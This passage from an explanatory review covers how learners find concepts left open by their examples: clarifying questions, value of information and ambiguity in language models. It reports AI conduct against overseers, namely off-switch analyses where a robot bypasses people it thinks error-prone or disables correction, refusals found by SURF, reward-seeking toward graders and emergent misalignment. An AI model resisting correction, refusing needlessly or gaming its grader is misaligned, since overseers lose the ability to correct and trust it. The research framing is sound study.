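The experiment tested only the question, not the detector, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. They also told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody had a chance to say they didn't care about the laptop. Naming the feature did not reduce participants' reported workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

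The question was ambiguous. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the cup as far away as they could. The standard deviation of this feature across participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. A robot that finds the right feature can therefore still get conflicting demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behavior, or asking first whether the feature matters.

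### What if a feature never varied?

Merker and colleagues mention that a feature may stay constant during training because the setting doesn't allow it to vary. But their detector treats low variance as a sign that the teacher attended to the feature. In the numerical example above, the odds of attention approach 512 to 1 as the variance approaches zero. A laptop that stayed in the same far corner throughout training could produce this result even if the teacher never thought about its position.

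This can go badly wrong in the four-scene example, where the closest equivalent of demonstrations is the two scenes that the person called good. Only the valley varied between them, so the detector would flag the valley, which the labels already cover, and treat minds and wind as adequately taught. A language model might remove the valley from the flagged features, but the robot would still not ask about puppets.

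Better reference distributions could correct the mistake. If the simulated teachers worked with the laptop fixed in its corner, its distance would vary little whether or not they attended to it. The two distributions would then nearly coincide, and the robot would fall back on its prior. Hayes and colleagues' model makes the same correction for a filtered sample, and both corrections require the learner to know which cases it could have been shown.

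With a list of features, the learner could also check directly for any that never varied. In the four scenes, this check finds minds and wind at once. In a realistic setting it would find many more, since every demonstration might take place indoors, on a weekday and at sea level. The learner would then have to narrow the list to relevant features, but it could do this with the same relevance judgment that Merker and colleagues already get from a language model.

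### Other meanings that satisfy the same rules

Some systems, called *neurosymbolic*, combine a neural network that recognizes concepts in an image with explicit rules that reason about them. The designers write the rules, and the system learns only what the words in them refer to. Suppose the rule is that a scene is good if the figure is happy and has a mind. The network has a detector for each concept, but the labels cover only whole scenes. If the network swaps the names of the two detectors, every verdict stays the same. The mistake would show up only with another rule, such as "never switch off anything that has a mind", which would protect whatever is happy instead.

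Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) detect such shortcuts by searching for other assignments of meanings that satisfy the same rules. In their main example, a network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The only rules are that the first and last digits add up to 3, the middle two add up to 3, and no digit is used twice. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, and seven of them are wrong.

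Labels for individual outputs can eliminate wrong assignments. The method asks about the output to which the remaining assignments give the most different meanings. Here, if the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, which leaves two assignments. A label for the second output then identifies the correct one. In general, if *N* assignments remain and there are *r* possible meanings, the learner needs at least log_*r*(*N*) answers, rounded up. It never needs more answers than the number of outputs on which the assignments disagree. In this example, the bounds are two and four.

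Checking only whether two meanings can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one does not. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of rules allows only one assignment of meanings to outputs is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

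Their search took about half a second or less on eight benchmark problems, the largest with 21 outputs. To remove the shortcuts, the repair procedure had to fix the meaning of only one or two outputs on four tasks with handwritten digits. On one driving task, it had to fix the meaning of all 21, so the rules saved no work. On another, it did not succeed within 100 attempts. The researchers gave the search only a few made-up examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

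The procedure is meant for designers checking their rules before training, so it takes the intended assignment as an input. A learner would not have that assignment, but it could still run the same search, since finding any two valid assignments is enough to show that the rules are ambiguous.

### What each method has to be given

The methods differ mainly in where the rival concepts come from. The table shows what each method requires and whether it would reveal that the four scenes provide no information about smiling puppets.

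| Method | What it needs | Would it find the missing puppets? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new random seeds | Cases on which to compare the copies | Only if the cases include a smiling puppet and the copies happen to differ on it |
| DivDis and Aligned AI's method | Unlabeled cases in which the features come apart | Probably, if they include smiling puppets |
| Variance across demonstrations | A list of features and simulated teachers | No, because it would read the constant feature as well taught |
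| Search for other assignments | Explicit rules and a list of concepts | Only if the list includes having a mind |

Unlabeled data are often the easiest of these to collect, but ordinary photographs rarely contain the cases that a powerful system might create. A feature list can cover such cases before anyone has seen one, since a designer can write "has a mind" without having a picture of a puppet, but the list can also omit the feature that matters. Using both could partly fill these gaps. The designer could use the list to choose which combinations of features to look for or generate, and use the unlabeled data to find differences missing from the list.

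## When should the learner ask, defer or act, and what should it ask?

If a learner lists every feature that its examples never varied, the list will include the presence of a mind, but also irrelevant features such as wind, elevation and the day of the week. For this reason, Soares worried that a system might spend weeks asking about wind and elevation, and ask about brains only after the programmers had lost interest.

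If 1,000 features never varied in the labeled examples and only one of them matters, a learner that asks about them in random order will need about 500 questions on average to find it. Measuring disagreement among hypotheses does not by itself improve the order, so the learner also needs a *relevance prior*, an estimate of how likely people are to care about each feature. Even with a rough prior, the learner needs at most 20 questions if the important feature ranks among the top 20.

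Soares also suggested that such a prior might come from the system's own model of people. If that model is good enough, it may already contain the information needed to infer that people care more about brains than about breezes. The hard part would be designing the system to use this information correctly.

### Language models as a relevance prior

Language models contain a lot of information about what people care about, and roboticists have begun to use it. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.) Each demonstration came with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers described the scene at each moment, including the positions of the arm, the laptop and the person. GPT-4o read the instruction and marked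 each number as relevant or irrelevant.

The training procedure then added random noise to the irrelevant numbers, one at a time, and penalized any change in the learned reward *r*:

penalty = Σ (1 − *m*_*j*) |*r*(*s*^(*j*)) − *r*(*s*)|,

where *m*_*j* is 1 if number *j* is relevant and 0 if not, and *s*^(*j*) is the state *s* with noise added to that number. This discourages the robot from using a number marked irrelevant but does not prevent it. The researchers also tried deleting those numbers altogether. That worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's, while the penalty tolerated GPT-4o's mistakes. The full method outperformed earlier ones that learn from language by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data.

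The table shows how accurate GPT-4o's marks were. In the last row, GPT-5 first clarified the vague instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points.

| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 79% | 100% |
| Vague ("Stay away") | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

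The last column matters more for a learner deciding what to ask, because missing a relevant feature can leave a gap that nobody asks about, whereas wrongly marking a feature as relevant wastes a question. GPT-5's clarifications included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. It was prompted to list every plausible meaning but gave only 1.12 on average, so when it was wrong, it often offered no alternative. The method didn't include checking with a person.

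*Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, uses a language model to direct a robot's questions to a person. The robot sorts features into those its teacher demonstrated well, those left underspecified (which it detects from their variance) and those the language model classifies as irrelevant. It then updates its prior over how much each feature matters. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and resets the underspecified ones to a flat prior. For the irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior near zero, more tightly when the language model assigns a higher probability that they are irrelevant.

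The robot next shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty now concerns the underspecified features, so the two movements differ mainly in those. In simulations, the learned reward was 13.0% better than with standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The advantage was largest after four questions, at 30.8%. A version that used only the judgments about irrelevant features improved less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the features the teacher had neglected.

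In the four-scene example, such a prior would let the learner skip wind and ask about minds. But if the language model wrongly assigned a very low probability to minds affecting the verdict, the learner would expect almost no information from a question about a puppet, so it would never ask the question that could correct the error.

A language model would probably rank minds above wind, since people have written many stories about puppets and robots that only seem to have feelings. It may be less reliable about things so obvious to people that they rarely write them down. Soares wondered how many such "too obvious" insights lie in our "anthropocentric blind spots". A prior learned from human writing could have the same blind spots as the designers who chose the examples. The learner could set aside some questions for features that the prior ranks low, but it would take a long time to reach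 any particular one. If one question in five went to a random feature out of 1,000, this would take about 2,500 questions on average.

### The value of an answer

Even a question about a relevant feature may not be worth a person's time. Decision theorists measure the *value of information*, the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of acting now. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question *q* in a way that amounts to

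*V*(*q*) = Σ *p*(*o*) max_*y* E[*U*(*y*) | *o*] − max_*y* E[*U*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *o*, *y* runs over the options open to the system, and *U* is how good the outcome is for the person. The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose the learner from the four-scene example can create a scene, defer, or ask a question first and then decide. Deferring is worth 0, creating a good scene is worth 1, and wrongly creating a windy scene is worth −1. Wrongly creating puppets is worth −100, perhaps because the system would make a great many of them. Asking a question subtracts 0.2, and people's answers are always right.

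| Case | Chance it is good | Act now | Ask first | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling puppet, no wind | 0.55 | −44.45 | 0.35 | 0 | Ask |
| Happy person, wind | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | Act |
| Smiling puppet, no wind, for the strong-sampling learner | 0.18 | −81.82 | −0.02 | 0 | Defer |

In the first row, acting is worth 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 100 = −44.45. If the learner asks, it creates the puppet only after hearing that the scene is good, which is worth 0.55 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.35. In the second row, a mistake is unlikely and would do little harm, so acting is worth more than asking. The third row uses the estimate of a learner that assumes strong sampling and has seen ten good scenes without puppets. This learner assigns such a low probability to puppets being good that it neither builds them nor asks about them. This avoids harm, but if puppets are good, the learner won't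 find out.

Let *p* be the chance that the case is good, *g* the gain from acting if it is, *L* the loss from acting if it isn't and *c* the penalty for asking a question. Asking is better than acting if (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, and better than deferring if *pg* > *c*. The learner should therefore ask about the windy scene if the loss from a mistake would be more than 2. If the possible loss is 100, the learner should ask before building puppets unless it thinks the chance that they are bad is below 0.2%. A relevance prior that gives minds a probability below 0.2% would still let the learner build puppets without asking. The loss of 100 is also a value judgment, so the designers must supply it or the learner must estimate it.

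Unreliable answers can also make deferring the best choice. Suppose people give the wrong answer about the puppet 10% of the time. One answer of "good" raises the chance that the puppet is good from 55% to 92%, but acting is still worth −7.4. The learner could act safely only once "good" answers outnumber "not good" answers by three. If each question subtracts 0.2 from its payoff and the errors are independent, the learner should expect to lose more by asking than it could gain. But if the same answers settled two such decisions, asking would be worthwhile. A learner that will use its concept many times should therefore also count an answer's value for later decisions.

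The most informative question is not always the most valuable, because its answer may not affect what the system does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would reveal something about the traveler but could not affect the choice, while asking about something such as the arrival deadline could. Similarly, if none of a system's plans involve wind, it doesn't need to find out whether wind matters.

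*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act afterward. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

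On ambiguous factual questions, versions of the method that used information gain or an entropy threshold came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterward, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, because it could also learn by acting. This approach makes sense only when mistakes are easy to reverse. Ordinary reasoning models did not balance asking and acting well, and they generally asked for less clarification when they used more reasoning effort.

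### What kind of question should it ask?

Many active learners request labels for borderline cases, where their current hypothesis is least certain. This helps if the hypothesis is roughly right, but it would not have exposed the mistake in the tank story. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, and every picture with a tank scores 80 or more while every picture of empty woods scores 20 or less. A network that has learned to recognize brightness is uncertain only about the cutoff. It shows a person random patterns of medium brightness, and the person, seeing no tanks, labels them all "not a tank". Six labels are enough to settle on one of the 60 possible cutoffs. The network then classifies only pictures scoring 80 or more as tanks, and its confidence in the wrong concept has increased.

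Asking for the label of a picture of empty woods in bright sunshine would have exposed the mistake. But the network would confidently classify that picture as showing a tank, so a learner that asks only about uncertain cases would skip it. The learner has to compare different concepts that fit the labels, as well as look for the exact boundary of one.

**Contrasting pairs** can draw a person's attention to the feature in doubt. The learner might show a smiling person and a smiling puppet in otherwise identical scenes and ask which is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* tested such comparisons with 12 people, who judged pairs of robot movements. The robot learned significantly better rewards when it used its informed prior or told people which feature was in doubt, and doing both helped further. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the robot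 the correct list of underspecified features, so the study does not show whether it would have asked about the right ones on its own.

Choosing between two movements was much less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm by hand, but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. Focusing people on one feature also had a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. For value concepts, a preference also doesn't show whether either option is good, because someone who prefers the smiling person to the puppet may still think that both scenes are good, or that neither is.

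Multiple-choice questions can separate several concepts at once. In *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but in that photo she is also the only person smiling and the only blonde. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling would fit equally well. The paper's tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of three people: Alice, a smiling person who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling. It asks who should stay unblurred. Each option corresponds to a group of programs, and the tool tries to make these groups similar in size so that any answer eliminates many programs.

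For the four scenes, the learner could describe a smiling puppet in still air and a happy person in the wind, and ask which of the two are good. "Both" would mean that looking happy is enough, "only the person" would mean that a mind is required, and "only the puppet" would mean that wind is not allowed. "Neither" would show that none of the three concepts is right. A learner that asked only about the puppet could miss this if, as in the earlier example, a good scene requires both a mind and still air.

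When every answer was correct, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. Methods that ask for labeled examples failed in about 15% to 24% of the tasks, usually because they stopped once the remaining programs agreed on every available input, even though those programs differed on other inputs. In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of the questions that asked them to produce the correct output for an example. Producing an output could mean filling in a whole table, so giving a simple verdict on a scene should be easier. Socrates had the advantage that the intended program was always among its candidates.

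The remaining 11.5% of answers were wrong, which is a concern because Socrates permanently discards every program that conflicts with an answer. When the stakes are higher, a learner could instead give those programs a low probability and check with another question.

**Naming the rival concepts** is the most direct approach. The learner might ask, "Do you mean figures that look happy, or figures that look happy and have minds?" Such a question can expose the mistake about tanks and sunshine without any new pictures, but the learner must be able to put its hypotheses into words. People may also interpret the words differently, as they did when a robot asked them about "distance to the laptop". It is safer to name the concepts and also show a case that fits one but not another, so that the learner can check one answer against the other.

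### Training assistants to ask useful questions

A system could also learn from experience when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting was not enough. One benchmark includes ambiguous questions, such as what a company's tax loss was when the table covers two years. When a prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to ask for clarification, it asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

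The researchers then trained the model with two rewards. One measured how much the user's reply increased the probability that a frozen copy of the model gave to the right answer. The other rewarded asking about ambiguous questions and penalized both failing to ask about them and asking about clear ones. The trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

This is a large improvement, but only 16% of the questions in that benchmark are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary.

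Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. They started from long descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details and rewarded the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user. The assistant, a version of Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per missing detail. Training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made no clear difference when the assistant could not ask anything, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. When the trained models could choose when to stop asking, they often stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

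In one study, 76 people each tried to recreate a photograph by writing a request and answering an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions also improved the image's similarity to the photograph almost twice as much. But people had to read and write more with it, about 267 words instead of 195, so counting questions can understate how much work they create.

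These participants could look at a picture of the right answer whenever they wanted. Someone judging whether a smiling puppet is good has no such picture and may not have made up their mind.

Huang and colleagues trained their agent on how much asking a question helped. They ran the agent several times from the same point in a conversation with a particular question and several times without it, then compared the results. Measuring the benefit matters because an agent may ignore or misuse an answer, and because the benefit of a question changes as the agent improves. They tested some questions that their method predicted would be useful and others chosen regardless of the prediction, so that they could find questions the method had undervalued. The agent had the best average score in all ten test settings, leading by up to 13.2 percentage points.

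All three training methods rely on knowing what was missing, such as which details the researchers removed or which questions were ambiguous. Designers could create similar data for value concepts by taking a large set of labeled scenes, removing every one that contains a puppet, and rewarding the learner for asking about puppets. But they can only remove features they already know about, so this training might not help with features nobody has considered.

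### Will an uncertain system keep deferring?

Asking is useful only if the system lets the answer change what it does. Soares pointed out that a system that values smiling machines might predict that more training data would lower the rating it gives them. If it acts on its current ratings, it may then try to disable its own learning process.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, argues that uncertainty can give a system a reason to accept correction. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Let *U*_*a* be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0, as in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). If the person always makes the right decision, leaving it to them is worth

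E[max(*U*_*a*, 0)], which is at least max(E[*U*_*a*], 0).

For the smiling puppet, letting the person decide is worth 0.55, switching off is worth 0 and acting is worth −44.45. This is the value-of-information calculation with no penalty for asking. The robot defers because it can learn from the person's decision. The more certain the robot is, the less it gains from deferring.

The argument also depends on how reliable the robot estimates the person to be. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. For the happy person in the wind, letting them decide is worth 0.9(1 − *e*) − 0.1*e* = 0.9 − *e*, while acting without permission is worth 0.8. The robot therefore does better by bypassing anyone it expects to be wrong more than 10% of the time. In general, when the gain and the loss are equal, the robot stops deferring once it estimates that the person is more likely to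 be wrong than it is, so a robot that is 99% confident stops deferring to anyone with an error rate above 1%. In the puppet case, the possible loss is so large that the robot does better by switching itself off if the person is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

Critics object that this kind of deference is temporary, because the robot can learn what people want by watching and questioning them, and once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from their decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the game's creators themselves raised another possibility, that a robot with a different source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide.

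A robot can become confident that it knows what people want without good evidence, as the strong-sampling learner does. It may then still need people to correct it, even if a robot that had really learned what they want would not. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Carey showing that a robot with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality may resist correction.

A prior that leaves out the right concept can also lead a learner to discount correction. Suppose a learner gives no probability to any hypothesis that involves minds. When a person objects to the puppets, the learner can explain the objection only as a mistake. It then raises its estimate of how often people are wrong, which gives it even less reason to defer.

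Other proposals try to make deference depend less on what the system believes about human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the system is already trying to do what people want, and building such a system is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) in a version of the off-switch game.

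A simpler safeguard is to require approval for any action unlike those people have already approved, however confident the system is. Plaut and colleagues' learner similarly asks its mentor about unfamiliar cases. Designers could limit the number of questions by applying the approval rule only to actions that would be hard to undo.

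## Do language models notice that their examples are ambiguous?

Most of the learners described so far keep a list of hypotheses, or train several predictors and compare them. An ordinary language model does neither in a way researchers can inspect, so they have to judge from its answers whether it has detected that its examples are ambiguous.

Examples can reach a language model in two ways. A user can put them in a *prompt*, followed by a new case. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, and because the model answers in words, its reply could say that the examples fit two concepts. If the prompt contained the four scenes, for instance, the reply could include a question about puppets. Developers can also use examples for *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the weights of an already trained model until the labeled answers become likely. Fine-tuning has no step for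 clarifying what a label meant, so a model fine-tuned on the four scenes would just label a smiling puppet good or not good.

### Prompts that fit two tasks

Early experiments tested whether models pick the intended task, not whether they notice that more than one task fits the examples. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences with two features each. "The researcher is in the museum", for example, has a human subject and an indoor location, so a label of X could depend on either. In one experiment, people and models saw two labeled sentences and an instruction with the name of the feature blanked out. People and many of the models then labeled a third sentence correctly about half the time, as they would by guessing. They could answer only X or Y, so a person or model that noticed the ambiguity could not report it.

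The one exception was that people were always right when the hidden feature was whether the sentence contained a "not", presumably because negation stood out to them. Their preference for negation would have misled them if the hidden feature had been the other one in those sentences, whether they contained a proper noun.

In another experiment, people and models labeled up to 20 sentences and saw the right answer after each. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of showing which one matters, so after five sentences both features still fit only about 6% of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained on human feedback, did better than people, but all the models did considerably worse than an ideal Bayesian learner.

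Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. Training on ambiguous examples therefore helped the model use later evidence to identify the intended feature, but it did not reward the model for pointing out the ambiguity.

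*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which reading a model prefers when its examples fit more than one. In one case, every review labeled 1 was a positive review of a movie and every review labeled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant. After 16 such examples, GPT-3 models labeled new reviews mostly by sentiment, so a positive restaurant review usually got a 1. The task closest to a value concept used online comments, with toxicity as the intended concept. There, the models showed no clear preference for toxicity over features such as the religion a comment mentioned.

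A model could also keep a strong preference despite examples that contradicted it. Si and colleagues tried to steer text-davinci-002 toward the less obvious feature by including examples that only this feature could explain. The share of test cases that the model labeled by this feature rose from 30.5% to 51.6%. A learner that dropped every contradicted hypothesis would have reached 100%. Adding a short explanation after each example worked better, raising the share to 64.3%. A designer who finds a gap in a prompt should therefore add the missing cases and also state which feature matters.

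Models can also have useful uncertainty that they don't put into words. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, studied image and text classifiers that could choose which examples a person would label next. In one set of training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The classifier repeatedly selected the photographs it was least confident about for labeling. When pretrained on a large, general image collection, it picked many birds on the atypical background and needed only a fifth as many labels as with randomly chosen photographs. Without pretraining, selecting photographs this way didn't help and sometimes hurt.

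The researchers suggest this happened because birds and backgrounds were much easier to tell apart inside the pretrained network, and a network can hardly be unsure which of two features matters unless it represents both. The result makes asking about uncertain cases look more promising than it did in the tank example, where the network was confidently wrong. But some of the training photographs broke the pattern, and the pool contained plenty of mismatched birds to ask about. The method also requested a fixed number of labels in each round, so it never had to determine whether a question was necessary.

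### What newer models do with an ambiguous request

In the number game, OpenAI's o1-mini answered like a learner that picks a single hypothesis. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that it may not consider several hypotheses at once, but they leave testing this to future work.

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent behavior, though with ambiguous requests instead of ambiguous labels. One way to detect ambiguity is to give a model the same request several times and see whether its answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this with incomplete descriptions of programming tasks. On average, the resulting programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written from complete descriptions. Yet for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically, so a detector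 based on disagreement would miss the ambiguity. Drawing up to 25 programs did not reliably produce the intended one either.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous. When given only the question, they answered without mentioning any doubt. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

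A designer could therefore ask the model whether a set of labeled examples fits more than one concept and, if so, have it describe a case on which the concepts disagree. This check takes almost no effort, though models recognize ambiguous questions imperfectly and may do worse with labels, where the ambiguity lies in what all the examples have in common rather than in any one sentence.

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers might also signal that its examples are ambiguous, but there is reason to treat them with caution. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that networks learn probabilities less accurately when many next words are plausible, which is what they mean by "ambiguity". Storing a distribution over *k* equally likely words takes roughly *k* times as much capacity as storing a single certain word. This should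 matter little when a model chooses between "good" and "not good", but more when it has to spread its probability over many possible descriptions of a concept.

### The preferred reading can flip during training

A model's preference between two readings may also depend on when its developers stopped training it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 3, a family of open models. In one prompt, they gave 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asked for 68 − 60. "Do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" both fit the examples, but the first gives 8 and the second gives 4.

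On prompts of this kind, the largest OLMo 3 model did the arithmetic 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At 2.19 trillion tokens it never did, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so checking them would not have revealed these swings. A single further training step barely changed the model's behavior, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models were steadier on easy tasks but showed the same swings on harder ones.

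Some of the prompts concerned truth, which is closer to a value concept. In the examples, every true statement sounded true and every false one sounded false. The researchers then tested the models on statements such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds false. Here too, checkpoints switched between labeling statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

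These swings could help detect ambiguity, because a developer who saves checkpoints already has many slightly different models to compare and wouldn't have to train a network 50 times, as D'Amour and colleagues did. If neighboring checkpoints disagree about smiling puppets, the examples probably don't settle whether puppets count, though agreement would again prove little. A checkpoint's behavior on one dataset was also a poor predictor of its behavior on another, so the developer would have to test the particular concept being taught.

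Fine-tuning can produce similar reversals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The code in a training example might copy a file and silently give every user permission to change it. A test question might be "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The training examples fit both a narrow reading, that the model should write careless programs, and a broad one, that it should act like someone who doesn't mind causing harm.

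Wen and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning from many OLMo 3 checkpoints and measured how much it changed the probability of choosing a misaligned answer. The change switched sign repeatedly across checkpoints. The same insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, so the code alone did not determine which reading the model would learn.

### Narrow training, broad behavior

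Insecure code looks suspicious, but ordinary training data can have the same problem, because developers assemble it from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviors to such datasets in Tülu 3, an open model from the institute Ai2, which published the training data.

One dataset of about 11,000 prompts was meant to teach Tülu 3 to push back against false assumptions. About 250 of these had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the right response was that he didn't. Both "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any claim about an invention phrased this way" fit these examples. Tülu 3 learned something close to the second, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

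To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different mixtures of examples. Removing the false inventions reduced the error, and so did adding questions about true ones. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims in every case, so the changes did little harm to the intended behavior. Adding the questions about true inventions is like adding a smiling puppet to the four scenes, and it was easy once the researchers knew what was missing.

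The format of a question can be an underspecified feature too. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the code's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove this behavior.

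Murray and colleagues also searched for such failures in commercial models from late 2025. Their tool, SURF, writes prompts with various combinations of features, scores the replies, and then focuses on the features that led to the worst ones. Each search for unjustified refusals returned 75 prompts. All of them caused such refusals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Because SURF deliberately looks for failures, these figures don't show how often users would encounter them. In another failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The training data for these models are not public, so the cause of their failures is inferred from Tülu 3.

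A broad reading of the examples can also concern values. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that favored free markets. They checked that the answers kept to economics. The examples fit both "favor markets when discussing economics" and "answer as a right-wing person would".

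The model's answers moved to the right on topics such as criminal justice and even on everyday matters such as food. Its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Left-leaning answers to the same economics questions shifted the model to the left. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point, so a check of its general abilities would not have revealed the change.

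When asked open questions about its views on various groups of people, the original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics did so 28% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on 100 conversations about music, reflecting the tastes of a conservative country fan, did so 51% of the time. "Right-wing" does not fully describe what the economics model learned, because its extremity score on prompts designed to draw out extreme *left-wing* views also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

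Tone alone could affect the model's behavior. In another dataset, the food safety advice was accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine, so a developer who checked only for accuracy would have approved every example. After this training, the model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning adds a competing interpretation of the examples that is unusually hard to rule out. A grader, often another program, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behavior on every training case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking*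 to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

More varied training examples helped in CoinRun because moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. They may not help here. The grader supplies the labels, so the hypothesis "do what the grader rewards" fits every new label too. If the grader mislabels an example, that example favors this wrong hypothesis over the intended one.

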